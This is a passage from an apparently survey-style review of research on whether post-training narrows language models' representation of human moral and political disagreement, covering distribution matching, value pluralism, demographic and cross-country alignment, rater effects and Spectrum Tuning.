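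Some of the chat models' gain on agreed questions may come from how their answers were measured. Hu and colleagues used the method that suited each kind of model, taking stated percentages from chat models and token probabilities from base models. This difference may also explain why chat models did better overall in this study but worse in the roadmap experiment, which used token probabilities throughout. Size probably mattered too. Chat models above 10 billion parameters consistently beat their base models, but below that size the base models tended to do better.

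The best chat model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, scored only 40.8. Models predicted stated attitudes better than they predicted choices, including those in the Moral Machine.

### Knowing the split without reproducing it

If chat models can state percentages reasonably well, their uniform answers do not show that they have lost their knowledge of how people disagree. In *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe*, Jang, Kim and Lee (2026) compared models' answers with their stated percentages, using target distributions that require no knowledge of people. They told GPT-4o to answer A 70% of the time and B 30% of the time. It answered A in all 200 separate calls, but when asked in a single call to state the distribution, it gave 70% and 30%.

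To see where this failure arises, Jang and colleagues ran five tasks of this kind on successive versions of OLMo 2. The table gives the average total variation distance from the requested distribution:

| Version of OLMo 2 | Distance from the target |
|---|---|
| Base model | 0.236 |
| After supervised fine-tuning | 0.321 |
| After DPO | 0.411 |
| After RLVR | 0.442 |

Supervised fine-tuning and DPO each account for a little over 40% of the total increase, and RLVR for about 15%. Each version builds on the one before, so these figures don't show what DPO or RLVR alone would do to a base model.

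A version of Qwen 2.5 trained on trillions of additional tokens, mostly code, did slightly better than the base model (0.168 against 0.203), while the instruction-tuned version did far worse (0.540). The decline therefore seems to come from training a model to give good replies, not simply from training it for longer.

GPT-4o showed the same split between knowledge and behaviour on 100 questions from US opinion surveys. Jang and colleagues described 100 people to the model, asked how each would answer, and added up the replies. The resulting distribution was 0.46 away from the real one, compared with 0.22 when they asked the model once for the population's percentages. In a smaller test with 50 repeats, GPT-4o gave the same answer every time for 57% of person-question pairs.

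GPT-4o did not reproduce the spread of opinion any better on the questions where it knew that spread well. Across questions, its errors in knowing the spread and in reproducing it had a correlation of only 0.008. This is good evidence that something other than ignorance causes the uniform answers, at least for survey questions.

Jang and colleagues recovered some of the spread by varying the order of the options, the phrasing of the question and the position of the description, which reduced the distance from 0.46 to 0.36. The simulated differences between Democrats and Republicans also came closer to the real ones, so the added variation was not just noise. However, a user who asks a moral question once, in their own words, will see only one of these answers.

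### Everyday dilemmas from Reddit

The most direct evidence on moral disagreement comes from the Reddit dilemmas that Russo and colleagues collected. They asked ten chat models for as many verdicts on each dilemma as people had given. For the best single models, all from OpenAI, the share of "acceptable" verdicts differed from the human share by about 0.25 on average. The difference rose to about 0.34 where people were almost evenly divided.

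Part of that rise is arithmetic. If a share $c$ of people give the majority verdict, a model that always gives it is off by $1-c$, which is small when people agree and close to one half when they don't. A model that gives each verdict half the time has the opposite pattern, with an error of $c - 0.5$. The researchers sorted the dilemmas by consensus into five groups of almost equal size. At the midpoint of each group, these two simple strategies would have the following errors:

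| Share of people in the majority | Always the majority verdict | Each verdict half the time |
|---|---|---|
| 95% | 0.05 | 0.45 |
| 85% | 0.15 | 0.35 |
| 75% | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 65% | 0.35 | 0.15 |
| 55% | 0.45 | 0.05 |
| Average | 0.25 | 0.25 |

Both strategies average 0.25, the same as the best models, even though the second ignores the dilemma. The average is therefore a poor measure of how well a model captures moral opinion. The models clearly captured some of it, since their answers were close to people's on dilemmas with a clear majority, where a coin flip does badly.

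The error of 0.34 on the most divided dilemmas is more informative. It is lower than the 0.45 a model would get by always siding with the majority, but much higher than the 0.05 it would get by splitting its verdicts evenly. When people are evenly split, a model with an error of 0.34 gives one of the two verdicts about 84% of the time. The rising error therefore shows that the models fail to reproduce the division, not that they understand divided dilemmas less well than clear ones.

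According to the 2025 version of the study, the models' default verdict was usually "acceptable". It is unclear whether humans also gave this verdict more often, because the 2025 version lists 63% of the comments as approving and 27% as disapproving, while the 2026 conference version reverses the figures.

Some of the variety in the models' answers also came from temperature, a setting users can change that controls how often a model picks a less likely word. At a temperature of 1, the distance between GPT-4o mini's answers and people's was 0.25. At zero, where the model always picks the most likely word, the distance rose to 0.34, and it rose for every other model too. Mixing answers from all ten models reduced the distance to 0.22, only slightly better than the 0.23 for OpenAI's o1 alone. Giving a model the age and gender of a typical commenter did not help.

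All ten were chat models that had already been post-trained, so the study can't show that post-training caused the gap. A base model might give more varied verdicts and still match people poorly if that variation was unrelated to the dilemma. The study also forced a choice between "acceptable" and "unacceptable", which ruled out answers such as "it depends on what you promised him".

### Fewer values in the reasons

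Russo and colleagues compared the values that people and models mentioned in the short explanation accompanying each verdict. A language model extracted 3,783 different expressions of values, such as the emotional well-being of a particular brother, and the researchers grouped them into 60 values with the help of another model and five human reviewers.

The ten values that models mentioned most often made up 81.6% of all their mentions, while people's top ten made up 35.2% of theirs. Nine values were on both lists, so the models mostly used reasons that people also use, but relied on them much more heavily. Autonomy accounted for 22.3% of mentions by models and 5.5% by people. Inclusivity, communication and child welfare were among the values that were more common in people's explanations.

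A crowd of Reddit users will mention a wider range of things than ten models, because its members have different lives and writing styles. It is fairer to compare people and models one dilemma at a time. The average entropy of the values mentioned per dilemma, on a scale from 0 to 1, was 0.57 for people and 0.46 for models. The models' reasons were still narrower, but the gap was smaller than it appears from the top-ten figures. It was widest on the most divisive dilemmas, where people mentioned more values and the models mentioned the same few as usual.

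### Bringing disagreement back with a prompt

Russo and colleagues then tried to restore the missing variety without any further training. Their method, Dynamic Moral Profiling, tells the model which values to consider:

1. Count how often each of the 60 values appears in people's explanations.
2. Estimate a separate mix of values for each topic, which can differ moderately from the overall mix.
3. For each dilemma, draw one random profile from the topic's mix for every human judgment. A profile lists a few values with weights, for example honesty 0.5, care 0.3 and autonomy 0.2.
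4. Give the model one profile at a time and ask for a verdict and a reason.

This reduced the average difference to 8 percentage points, from 22 for the mixture of ten models. The researchers report this as a 64.3% improvement. The share of mentions for the models' ten most common values fell from 81.6% to 51.3%, and the entropy of the values rose to 0.52.

The profiles came from explanations of the same dilemmas used in the test, which could have made the method look better than it is, so the researchers collected 300 new ones. On the new dilemmas, the difference fell from 24 points to 11, a 54.2% reduction, so most of the improvement carried over.

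Almost any random variation in a prompt might also make a one-sided model look more like a divided crowd. But profiles drawn in the same way from the six broad categories of Moral Foundations Theory did not improve the match with people, so the specific values seem to matter. However, a profile of broad categories may also vary the prompt less. A better test would use 60 values drawn at random, without regard to how often people use them.

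The reported fall from 31 points to 5 on the most divided dilemmas is surprisingly large. With about 32 answers per dilemma, chance alone would produce an average error of about 7 points on an even split, even if the model's underlying probability matched the human share exactly. The 5-point figure may come from a different calculation, such as averaging over dilemmas before taking the difference.

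Despite these doubts, the method supports the idea that chat models keep much of what they need to represent disagreement. A profile specifies only which values to weigh, not how people judged the particular case, so the model has to infer what someone with those values would say.

### Reasoning training and disputed labels

Reasoning could help a model consider more points of view, but training on problems with one correct answer could teach it to look for one correct answer everywhere. Ni and colleagues tested this on their five datasets of hate speech, emotion and chatbot-preference labels. None contains moral dilemmas, although calling a post hateful is partly a moral judgment.

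The study used a random sample from each dataset and a set of 200 disputed items, on which between a third and a half of the annotators had disagreed with the majority. Models had to estimate what percentage of annotators would apply a label. The reasoning models came from the DeepSeek R1 series, and each was compared with an RLHF-tuned chat model built on the same base model.

On the disputed items, the reasoning models came closer to the human split in only 18% of 50 comparisons. On the random samples, their percentages were closer to people's in 62% of comparisons, but they predicted the majority label better in only 36%.

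Asking an RLHF model to think step by step had the opposite effect. It brought the model closer to people in 70% of comparisons on the disputed items. The published distances, averaged here over the five datasets and all model sizes, show how the three approaches compare:

| Approach on disputed items | No worked examples | Five worked examples |
|---|---|---|
| RLHF model, immediate answer | 0.260 | 0.243 |
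| RLHF model, step by step | 0.211 | 0.238 |
| Reasoning model | 0.246 | 0.264 |

Without worked examples, the reasoning models did slightly better than RLHF models that answered immediately, but worse than RLHF models that were also allowed to reason. The kind of reasoning that the reasoning models learned could explain why they did worse. Reasoning itself is an unlikely cause, because it improved the RLHF models' results.

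Ni and colleagues read 40 cases in which DeepSeek R1 and its RLHF counterpart gave different predictions. In 85% of them, R1's output focused on the annotation guidelines and treated them as if everyone would apply them the same way, while the RLHF model's output discussed how people from different backgrounds might react. This fits the idea that training on maths and code makes models favour a single answer, but the sample is small. Most of the smaller "reasoning" models were also trained to imitate R1's output instead of through their own reinforcement learning, so the study does not cleanly isolate the effect of RLVR.

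These distances are all large for disputed items. Because the minority was always between a third and a half, a program that answered "50%" every time would never be off by more than 0.167, and its average error would have been lower than any in the table. However, the models were not told that the items were disputed, and recognising disputed items is a large part of the task. A small language model trained on thousands of human labels had an average distance of 0.156.

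Longer reasoning didn't reliably help. Ni and colleagues forced the reasoning models to continue past the point where they would have stopped, and the results on disputed items did not improve significantly. In *SimBench*, more reasoning raised the score of OpenAI's o4-mini by about one point and lowered Claude 3.7 Sonnet's by about the same amount. Takemoto found that extended reasoning helps small models, but that finding is about average factor weights, not the split of judgments on any one case.

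Larger models were mainly better at predicting the majority label. Ni and colleagues found that performance on this task rose with model size in 86.7% of the settings they tested. Larger models matched the distribution of human labels more closely in 70% of settings on the random samples, but in only 56.7% on the disputed items.

### Several views in one answer

All the measurements so far capture variety only across many answers. Lake, Choi and Durrett (2024), in *From Distributional to Overton Pluralism*, argue that this misses part of what post-training does. If ten people ask a base model whether it was wrong to skip a sister's wedding, some may get a "yes" and others a "no". A chat model may tell all ten that it depends on what the guest had promised and why they stayed away, so each person sees more than one side even though the answers hardly vary.

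The terms "distributional pluralism" and "Overton pluralism" come from Sorensen and colleagues. A model has distributional pluralism if the spread of its answers matches the spread in a population. It has Overton pluralism if a single response covers all the reasonable answers. "Overton" refers to the Overton window, a political science term for the range of ideas the public finds acceptable at a given time.

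Lake and colleagues compared a 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 base model with its chat version on 434 short questions about controversial topics. Each model answered every question five times, and GPT-4 classified each answer as "yes", "no", "both" or "other". Most of the base model's answers took a side. The chat model answered "both" much more often, and its five answers to a question usually had the same stance. Its answers averaged 412 words, compared with 37 for the base model.

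The researchers then looked for useful information that the chat model had dropped. On 50 open-ended questions, such as "Who is the greatest woman in history?", GPT-4 rated how helpful each base model answer was and how much of its content the chat model's answer covered. The base answers with the most content missing from the chat model's answer tended to be the least helpful. Some of the variety that disappears in post-training is therefore irrelevant or badly written text.

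This is a fair reply to studies that count any drop in variety as a loss, but it doesn't overturn the findings on moral verdicts. Lake and colleagues tested small models on two English question sets and explicitly left out survey-type questions, where other researchers had found that opinions narrowed. They also didn't compare the views in the answers with the views people hold. In the Reddit study, where the models also had to explain their verdicts, their explanations drew on fewer values than people's did. Those explanations were meant to be concise and to support one verdict, so longer answers might have included more values.

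### When a list of views is enough

When someone wants advice and will read the whole reply, a model can describe several views in one answer instead of giving different verdicts to different users. That person gains nothing if the model would have told somebody else the opposite. If they ask whether to pay a brother's school fees, an answer that explains why some people would and others would not is more useful than a randomly chosen verdict, even if the random verdicts would match public opinion perfectly over thousands of users.

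The list has to contain the right views, however. *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models* (2026) proposes scoring it in two ways. If $O_H$ is the set of views that people support and $O_M$ the set that the model gives, then

$$\text{coverage} = \frac{|O_M \cap O_H|}{|O_H|}, \qquad \text{validity} = \frac{|O_M \cap O_H|}{|O_M|}$$

Suppose people hold four views about the missed wedding, and a model lists five views, three of which are among those four. Its coverage is 75% and its validity is 60%. A model could get full coverage by listing every possible view, so neither score means much alone. Both also depend on whose views count as $O_H$, which could differ for another group of people.

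A validity score also helps prevent false balance. The controversial set includes the question of whether there were dinosaurs on Noah's Ark, and presenting both sides as equally reasonable would be worse than answering "no". Sorensen and colleagues suggest that a model could state how much support each view has, although they note that models struggle to express certainty well.

People may not feel that a list of views represents them even when it includes their own. *Overton Pluralistic Reinforcement Learning for Large Language Models* (2026) describes a benchmark whose original instructions were to judge whether a particular user would feel that the entire response expresses their opinion. By that standard, a response that takes one side often beats one that covers several. The researchers changed the instructions to judge whether at least one part of the response matches the user's view,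 which favors responses that cover more views. A model's score can therefore depend on whether the test measures if a view is included or if the user would feel represented.

Russo and colleagues combined several value profiles into one explanation and asked 100 people to compare it with an ordinary explanation on five dilemmas each. Readers found the combined explanations more pluralistic and about as clear and useful, but preferred them in only 51.6% of comparisons. They apparently don't mind seeing several views, though they place little value on it. If raters feel the same way, ordinary preference tuning will do little to make a model list more views.

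A list of views is inadequate when the model has to return a single verdict. A moderation system must either remove a post or leave it up, and if it always resolves close cases in the same direction, the people on the other side lose every time. A list is also inadequate when proportions matter. A researcher who wants to predict survey results needs to know whether 5% or 45% of people share an objection, and the same list could describe either population.

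When a researcher needs only a population estimate, Jang and colleagues recommend asking the model for percentages, which preserves both the different views and the share of people who hold each. Even on the 25 survey questions where the stated percentages were least accurate, they were more accurate than simulated respondents, with a distance of 0.339 compared with 0.494. But researchers can't tell in advance whether the stated percentages are right for a population that nobody has surveyed.

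## Which groups' views trained models come closer to

Post-training has tilted several models' survey answers towards those of liberal, educated and well-off Americans, and away from those of people in countries such as Jordan and Nigeria, but only in relative terms. In the best-known case, tuning moved the model's answers farther from those of every political and income group, but the gap grew less for liberals and the rich. Studies of finished chat models consistently find that their answers are closer to those of people with degrees than to those of people without them, but findings on age and gender are mixed. Most of the differences are small.

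### How OpinionQA scores closeness

Much of this research builds on OpinionQA, a dataset introduced in *Whose Opinions Do Language Models Reflect?* (Santurkar, Durmus and colleagues, 2023). It contains 1,498 multiple-choice questions from Pew Research Center polls of Americans, on subjects such as abortion, guns, automation and personal relationships. Pew had recorded the respondents' backgrounds, so the researchers could compare each model's answers with those of 60 groups, including Democrats, widowed people and people over 65.

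They took a model's token probabilities for the answer letters as its spread of answers, and left out refusals. To compare that spread with a group's, they used the Wasserstein distance $W$, which takes the order of the options into account. If everyone in a group answers "a great deal", a model that answers "a fair amount" is closer to them than one that answers "not at all", whereas total variation would score both models the same. $W$ is the average number of steps along the scale that answers would have to move to turn one spread into the other. With $N$ options per question and a set of questions $Q$,

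$$\text{closeness} = \frac{1}{|Q|}\sum_{q \in Q}\left(1 - \frac{W_q}{N_q - 1}\right)$$

A score of 1 is a perfect match, and a score of 0 means the model and the group always choose opposite ends of the scale.

Suppose a question has four answers, from "strongly support" to "strongly oppose". Liberals split 50%, 30%, 15% and 5% over the four, and conservatives 10%, 20%, 30% and 40%. Two simple models would score as follows:

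| Model's answers | Closeness to liberals | Closeness to conservatives |
|---|---|---|
| Spread evenly over all four | 0.75 | 0.83 |
| Always "strongly support" | 0.75 | 0.33 |

Training that turned the first model into the second would not bring it any closer to actual liberals. But a ranking of groups by their closeness to the model would show a move to the left, because liberals would now be the closest group.

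### A model that moved away from everyone

Something similar happened to OpenAI's models. The table compares davinci, a base version of GPT-3, with text-davinci-003, which OpenAI had tuned with RLHF:

| Group | davinci | text-davinci-003 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Very conservative | 0.772 | 0.661 | −0.111 |
| Moderate | 0.792 | 0.705 | −0.087 |
| Liberal | 0.774 | 0.721 | −0.053 |
| Income under $30,000 | 0.801 | 0.692 | −0.109 |
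| Income of $100,000 or more | 0.777 | 0.708 | −0.069 |

The tuned model was further than the base model from every group's views, but closeness fell about twice as much for very conservative respondents as for liberals. The gap in closeness between those two groups grew from 0.002 to 0.060. The base model was closer to the poorest respondents than to the richest, but the tuned model was closer to the richest.

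Much of the general decline probably comes from overconfidence. On most questions, text-davinci-003 gave more than 99% of its probability to a single option. Santurkar and colleagues therefore also made a sharpened version of each group's answers, with the weight concentrated on the group's most common view. On contentious topics, text-davinci-003's answers converged on the sharpened views of liberals and moderates, such as approval of Joe Biden, to which it gave a probability above 99%. Measuring only majority agreement would have made the model look highly representative of Democrats, even though it captured none of the disagreement among them.

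The tilt was not uniform across subjects. On religion, text-davinci-003 and its predecessor text-davinci-002 were closest to conservatives.

Tuning on human feedback did not always have such a strong effect. A tuned model from another developer, AI21 Labs, stayed closest to moderates and to people on the lowest incomes, as the base models were. Compared with the company's untuned model of the same name, its closeness to conservatives was 0.020 lower and its closeness to liberals 0.002 higher, a much smaller shift than OpenAI's but in the same direction. The strong tilt therefore seems to come from something particular to OpenAI's later models rather than from human feedback in general.

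These comparisons are now mainly of historical interest. They are also imperfect, because developers had disclosed little about how they built the models, and the AI21 model that the researchers classed as a base model may already have had some instruction tuning. The models' distances from the general population are large by human standards, since each of the 60 groups matched that population better than any of the nine models did.

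### American opinion and the rest of the world

Post-training has a similar effect on closeness to different countries. Ryan, Held and Yang (2024), in *Unintended Impacts of LLM Alignment on Global Representation*, compared base and tuned versions of Llama 2 and Mistral, both with 7 billion parameters. They used 245 GlobalOpinionQA questions that pollsters had asked in all of seven countries. For each model, they measured agreement with American answers and subtracted agreement with another country's, so a positive number means that the model was closer to the United States:

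| United States compared with | Llama 2 | Llama 2 Chat |
|---|---|---|
| Jordan | +0.3 points | +4.5 points |
| China | +1.4 points | +3.1 points |
| Nigeria | −2.5 points | +3.5 points |

The other three chat models in the study, Tülu 2, Zephyr and Starling, followed a similar pattern. All four started from base models that were closer to Nigerian opinion than to American, and ended up closer to American. Their agreement with Germany, Australia and Brazil hardly changed relative to their agreement with the United States. The models therefore mainly became less like the three countries in the table, rather than specifically American.

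Some of this shift could again come from sharper answers, since a base model's wide spread of probability suits countries whose people are divided.

The figures for Llama 2 Chat also reflect all of post-training, because Meta never released the version that had only instruction tuning. The researchers could separate the stages on another task, in which models guessed a secret word from transcripts of a game played in American, Indian or Nigerian English. Instruction tuning of Mistral raised accuracy by 29.3 points for American English, 20.3 for Nigerian and 15.2 for Indian, and preference tuning then changed the results far less. The game tests comprehension rather than opinion, but the result fits Bhatia and colleagues' finding that instruction tuning influences a model's stances more than preference tuning does.

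Preference tuning might be able to correct the imbalance even if it does not cause most of it. Jian, Mou and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Representational Equality in Cross-country Value Simulation*, using 160 questions from the World Values Survey and respondents in 59 countries. They told each model to answer as a particular kind of person, such as a woman aged 18 to 24 in a given country, and compared its token probabilities with the answers of such people. They measured inequality by the coefficient of variation, the standard deviation of the countries' accuracy scores divided by their mean.

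Before any extra training, nine finished models generally predicted people's views more accurately for rich countries with wide internet access and effective governments than for countries such as Egypt, Jordan and Iraq. For example, over 95% of Iraqis and about 60% of Americans say they trust their family completely. The most accurate of the nine models, GLM-4-9B, predicted around 40% for both.

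The researchers then applied DPO and GRPO to five models, using each method once with human preference labels and once with labels from a GPT model. Most of the models were no more accurate than before, and in most of them inequality in accuracy stayed about the same or increased. Human labels preserved accuracy better than GPT labels did but did not consistently make it more equal.

This result is unsurprising because the training data came from Anthropic's comparisons of helpful and harmful replies, from which a model can learn very little about how much Iraqis trust their families. The result also does not conflict with the shift towards American opinion that Ryan and colleagues found. They measured a model's default answers, while Jian and colleagues measured how well a model can imitate other people, and started from models that had already been instruction-tuned.

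### Changing who gives the feedback

To find out whether the raters' backgrounds matter, researchers have to change the raters and keep everything else the same. Ali, Zhao and colleagues, in *Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment*, recruited 1,095 people in the United States and Germany. The participants rated answers to gender-related prompts on five qualities, including toxicity and emotional awareness. The researchers then used DPO to train separate versions of seven models on equal numbers of ratings from contrasting groups, and had GPT-4o-mini score what the new versions wrote:

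| Feedback from | Compared with feedback from | Effect on the model's answers |
|---|---|---|
| Liberals | Conservatives | 5.0 points more emotionally aware |
| White participants | Black participants | 4.7 points more emotionally aware |
| Women | Men | 3.4 points less toxic |

This is the clearest evidence that raters' identities can affect a model. The effects were statistically significant when pooled over the seven models, and they were specific. For example, training on women's toxicity ratings did not change emotional awareness.

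GPT-4o-mini judged all the models by the same standard, so the experiment does not show that they came closer to the views of the people whose ratings trained them. Conservative and Black participants had rated the original answers as more emotionally aware than liberal and white participants had. When a group is satisfied with most answers, its ratings give a model less contrast to learn from, so the model may change less. Conservative raters might also have preferred the answers that GPT-4o-mini marked down.

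A person's group is also a weak predictor of their ratings. When people rated toxicity, agreement within groups was only 0.33 to 0.44, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is full agreement. The training method mattered more than the group. When Ali and colleagues trained for both qualities at once, DPO reduced toxicity by 15.9 points and GRPO by 2.0.

### Whom finished models resemble

The remaining studies tested only finished models, and they cover quite different kinds of judgment:

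- Santy, Liang and colleagues (2023), in *NLPositionality*, had 612 online volunteers judge how acceptable 300 everyday actions are, such as telling a woman what to do. They correlated each group's average judgments with GPT-4's.
- Galarnyk, Shah and colleagues (2025), in *How Inclusively do LMs Perceive Social and Moral Norms?*, used 400 rules of thumb, such as "You should always help out your family with money". They asked 11 models what share of people would agree with each rule, and compared the replies with those of 100 Americans.
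- Wightman, Bied and De Bie (2026), in *People Are Not Just Their Countries*, compared 10 models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, with 50,116 respondents to the European Social Survey in 30 countries.
- Patel, Wenger and Buccafusco (2026), in *Ordinary, Reasonable Chatbots*, asked 26 models for legally reasonable quantities in 25 situations, such as how long a police traffic stop should take. They put the same situations to 500 people, half of whom gave a reasonable quantity and half an ideal one.

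The table shows which group the models were closest to:

| | Acceptability | Moral norms | European values | Reasonableness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Education | College or graduate school | Bachelor's degree (9 of 11 models) | Doctorate | Bachelor's degree or more |
| Age | 20–30 | 18–29 (9 of 11 models) | Depends on the model | 45 and over |
| Gender | Women | Women 6 models, men 5 | Women, slightly | Men |
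| Ethnicity | White | Not compared | Ethnic majority | White |
| Income | Not compared | $75,000–100,000 (8 of 11 models) | Higher incomes | Not compared |

Education is the only trait on which all four studies broadly agree. The descriptive studies also best match the before-and-after evidence on education, since Santurkar and colleagues found that base models were closer to the views of less educated people and OpenAI's tuned models to those of more educated people.

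Even so, agreement does not rise steadily with education. GPT-4's judgments of acceptability correlated at 0.69 with those of college-educated volunteers, 0.64 with those of people who had finished high school, and 0.61 with those of people with doctorates. The last figure may be low only because few people with doctorates took part. They supplied between two and three judgments for each action, compared with about 15 from college-educated volunteers. An average of so few judgments is noisy, which lowers the correlation.

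This problem affects the study's other comparisons. For ethnicity, gender and age, the group that gave the most judgments was also closest to GPT-4. Who volunteered could therefore explain some of GPT-4's apparent closeness to white people in their twenties. A fairer comparison would use the same number of judgments from every group.

### Why the studies conflict on age and gender

The two older studies found models closest to people under 30, while the 2026 study of reasonableness found them closer to people over 45. In Europe, the models were on average farthest from the youngest and oldest respondents, but the pattern varied a lot between models. Newer models may have moved towards older people. The different results could also come from the different questions, because a model may agree with older people about a reasonable interest rate but not about who should do the housework. Researchers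 would have to ask old and new models the same questions to find out.

The evidence from Galarnyk and colleagues is the weakest on age. Of their 100 participants, 26 were under 30, and only half of the participants judged any given rule, so the young group's answer came from roughly 13 people. Participants overall agreed with one another slightly less than chance would predict. The study also reports which group each model was closest to but not by how much, so a tiny lead counts as much as a large one.

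The same weakness affects its finding about income. The bracket that most models matched, $75,000 to $100,000, contained 15 people. No model was closest to people who earned more, which would be surprising if models' views were generally closer to those of richer people. The European evidence for a link with wealth is much better, because it comes from a large survey and the link appears in several measures, including current income, how well people feel they manage on it, and financial hardship in childhood.

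Trained models do not seem consistently closer to either men's or women's views. The difference between men and women in Europe was 0.0095 on a scale from 0 to 1, and it reversed for Claude Opus 4.7. GPT-4's judgments of acceptability had a correlation of 0.73 with women's and 0.69 with men's, while its judgments of reasonableness were only slightly closer to men's.

### How large the differences are

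In the study of reasonableness, the effect size $d$ was 0.25 for education, 0.22 for ethnicity, 0.20 for age and 0.10 for gender. Even for education, there is only about a 57% chance that a random set of answers from people with degrees would be closer to a model's answers than a random set from people without degrees.

Patel and colleagues report that all four differences are statistically significant, but this overstates how certain the differences are. The researchers ran their tests on simulated sets of answers drawn repeatedly from their data. Their test statistics imply about 10,000 draws for each group, although only about 250 people had judged what was reasonable. More draws make a difference look more certain without adding any information about the public. When the researchers compared the human groups directly, they found significant differences on only three of the 25 questions.

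The European differences are much better established because the survey is so large, but they are also modest. Wightman and colleagues asked each model every question 20 times, took its commonest answer, and scored how far this was from each respondent's:

| Comparison | Difference in closeness |
|---|---|
| Women and men | 0.010 |
| Most and least comfortable household finances | 0.039 |
| Protestants and the religious groups farthest from the models | 0.051 |
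| Sweden and Bulgaria | 0.090 |

On a ten-point question, a difference of 0.039 is about 0.4 points, and the difference between Sweden and Bulgaria is about 0.9 points. Muslims were the group farthest below the average, at −0.035.

Differences between models were larger than any of these. Average closeness to the whole population ranged from 0.581 to 0.745, so which model people use seems to matter more than which group they belong to. However, Claude Opus 4.7, which scored highest, often chose the middle of the scale. A middle answer is never very far from anyone's, so a high score can reflect caution as much as shared values.

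Education and income explain little of the difference between countries. The gaps hardly changed when the researchers reweighted each country to have the same mix of ages, incomes, education levels and other traits. Country alone explained 7% to 28% of the variation in individual scores, depending on the model, while country and 15 personal traits together explained 28% to 43%. Studies that report only national averages, as much cross-cultural research does, miss much of this variation.

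### Where the tilt could come from

A model could pick up a group's views from web text, instruction data, raters, or the rules a company sets for its products. These sources often reflect the same groups' views. People with degrees, for example, may write more of the web, rate more of the answers, and hold more of the jobs that involve writing the rules. If a model's views resemble those of educated people, any of the four sources could therefore explain it.

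The web text used in pretraining affects whose views a model comes closer to. The base models from OpenAI and AI21 both came closest to the views of moderates, people on lower incomes, Protestants and Catholics. Santurkar and colleagues suggest that the models are similar because they imitate similar pools of internet writers. Ryan and colleagues found a case in which later training failed to override pretraining. They put 554 questions about countries, such as which one has the best flag, to the reward model used to train Starling. For the countries in two Gallup polls, the reward model's ranking closely matched Americans' ranking (rank correlations of 0.93 and 0.85). But the Starling chat model's ranking stayed close to that of its base model, Mistral, and had little in common with the reward model's.

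Ryan and colleagues conclude that a reward model has little influence on subjects that don't come up in preference tuning. That is plausible, but they derived the chat model's ranking of countries from how predictable each statement was to the model. A country's name can make a statement more or less predictable regardless of any opinion about the country, so this measure could have hidden a real change.

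The low accuracy for poorer countries in the World Values Survey test is plausibly due to a shortage of text about them, but Jian and colleagues show only that accuracy correlates with wealth and internet use. Further training on text in six languages, including Arabic and Thai, improved average accuracy for each language group, but the gain for Arabic-speaking countries was only about 1.6%, and accuracy for Jordan fell.

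Models may also contain more information about these countries than their English answers suggest. The researchers asked Qwen 2.5 with 72 billion parameters whether Jordanians would put freedom or security first. It gave freedom a probability of 100% when asked in English, but gave security a probability of 79% when asked in Arabic. Among actual Jordanians, 90% chose security.

The effects of instruction data and raters are harder to separate. Only Llama 2 Chat learned from human preferences. Tülu 2, Zephyr and Starling learned from GPT-4's preferences and also shifted towards American opinion, so human raters cannot be the only cause of the shift. But GPT-4's preferences could reflect the views of OpenAI's own raters or staff.

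The argument that raters caused the liberal tilt in OpenAI's models rests on a demographic match. The raters for InstructGPT were mostly young, Southeast Asian or white, and college-educated, and the later OpenAI models were closest to liberal, well-off and well-educated people. Santurkar and colleagues warn against treating this as proof, since OpenAI has not disclosed the data or the raters behind its commercial models. Age is another reason for doubt. The base models matched older people badly before any rater was involved, so InstructGPT's near absence of raters over 65 may not explain why the tuned models matched them badly too.

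The experiment by Ali and colleagues shows that raters can affect at least a model's tone, but it doesn't show how much of any commercial model's tilt is due to raters.

Company policy is the least visible influence, and none of these studies isolates it. Wightman and colleagues suggest that the models' distance from religious respondents may come partly from questions about gender equality and same-sex couples, on which most models either decline to answer or support equal rights. A written rule against discrimination would produce that pattern, but so would liberal raters or liberal example answers. To separate the effect of instructions from that of raters, researchers could have the same raters work under two sets of instructions, train the same base model on each set of ratings, and compare the resulting difference with the effect of changing the raters.

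### Political opinions as a stand-in for moral judgments

Most of this evidence concerns public opinion, which only partly overlaps with morality. Some survey questions, such as those about abortion, are moral as well as political. But a model's answers about trust in institutions are little help in predicting whether it would blame someone for breaking a promise. Only 12 of the 160 World Values Survey questions that Jian and colleagues used were about ethical values, and these made up one eleventh of the score.

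The study of reasonableness gives a concrete reason not to infer one from the other. A model with liberal opinions might be expected to limit the powers of the police and of employers. The models instead allowed more than people did:

| What is reasonable? | People's median | Models' median |
|---|---|---|
| Detention of an immigrant before removal | 10 days | 90 days |
| Length of a traffic stop | 12 minutes | 15 minutes |
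| Ban on working for a competitor | 6 months | 12 months |

Patel and colleagues note that this conflicts with other findings of a liberal lean. They suggest that their questions may be less obviously political, or that their participants, whose politics they did not record, may have been unusually liberal. The models may also have repeated figures from existing laws and contracts, in which case their answers would reflect what they had read about legal practice rather than a view of what is fair.

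Which groups a model resembles also depends partly on whether the questions are about abstract values or practical controversies. The European survey includes 21 short descriptions of people with different priorities, and respondents say how much each person is like them. For the GPT and DeepSeek models, a respondent's country explained much less of the variation in how close respondents were to the model on these items than on the full set of questions. Two people can hold the same general values and still disagree about immigration or same-sex couples.

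The two studies that directly address everyday moral norms have the least dependable group comparisons, and neither included a base model. One of them asked models how many people would agree with a rule, which tests a model's knowledge of opinion more than its own verdict. The claim that post-training brings moral judgments closer to those of educated liberals is therefore extrapolated from political surveys. No study described here has tested it by comparing a base model and its post-trained version with different groups' verdicts on the same moral cases.

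## Training methods that keep human disagreement

Some post-training methods keep the spread of a model's answers as close to people's as it was in the base model, and sometimes bring it closer. The narrowing of answers after post-training therefore seems to come from the usual training data and objectives, not from further training itself. But the best-tested of these methods produces a poor chatbot, and researchers have barely tried these methods on moral verdicts.

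### Learning from many answers at once

Sorensen, Newman and colleagues (2025), in *Spectrum Tuning*, train a base model on collections of answers that share a source. The source can be one person filling in a survey, a whole population, or a random process such as a biased coin. Each training example takes four steps:

1. Write a short description of the task, such as predicting one person's survey responses.
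2. Gather many answers from that source, with the question each one answers if there is one.
3. Put them in random order after the description.
4. Have the model predict each answer in turn, and count only the answers in the loss, not the description or the questions.

The data come from more than 40 sources and include survey responses, individual ratings, haikus and draws from shuffled cards. The model trains on the data only once, so it has little chance to memorise particular answers.

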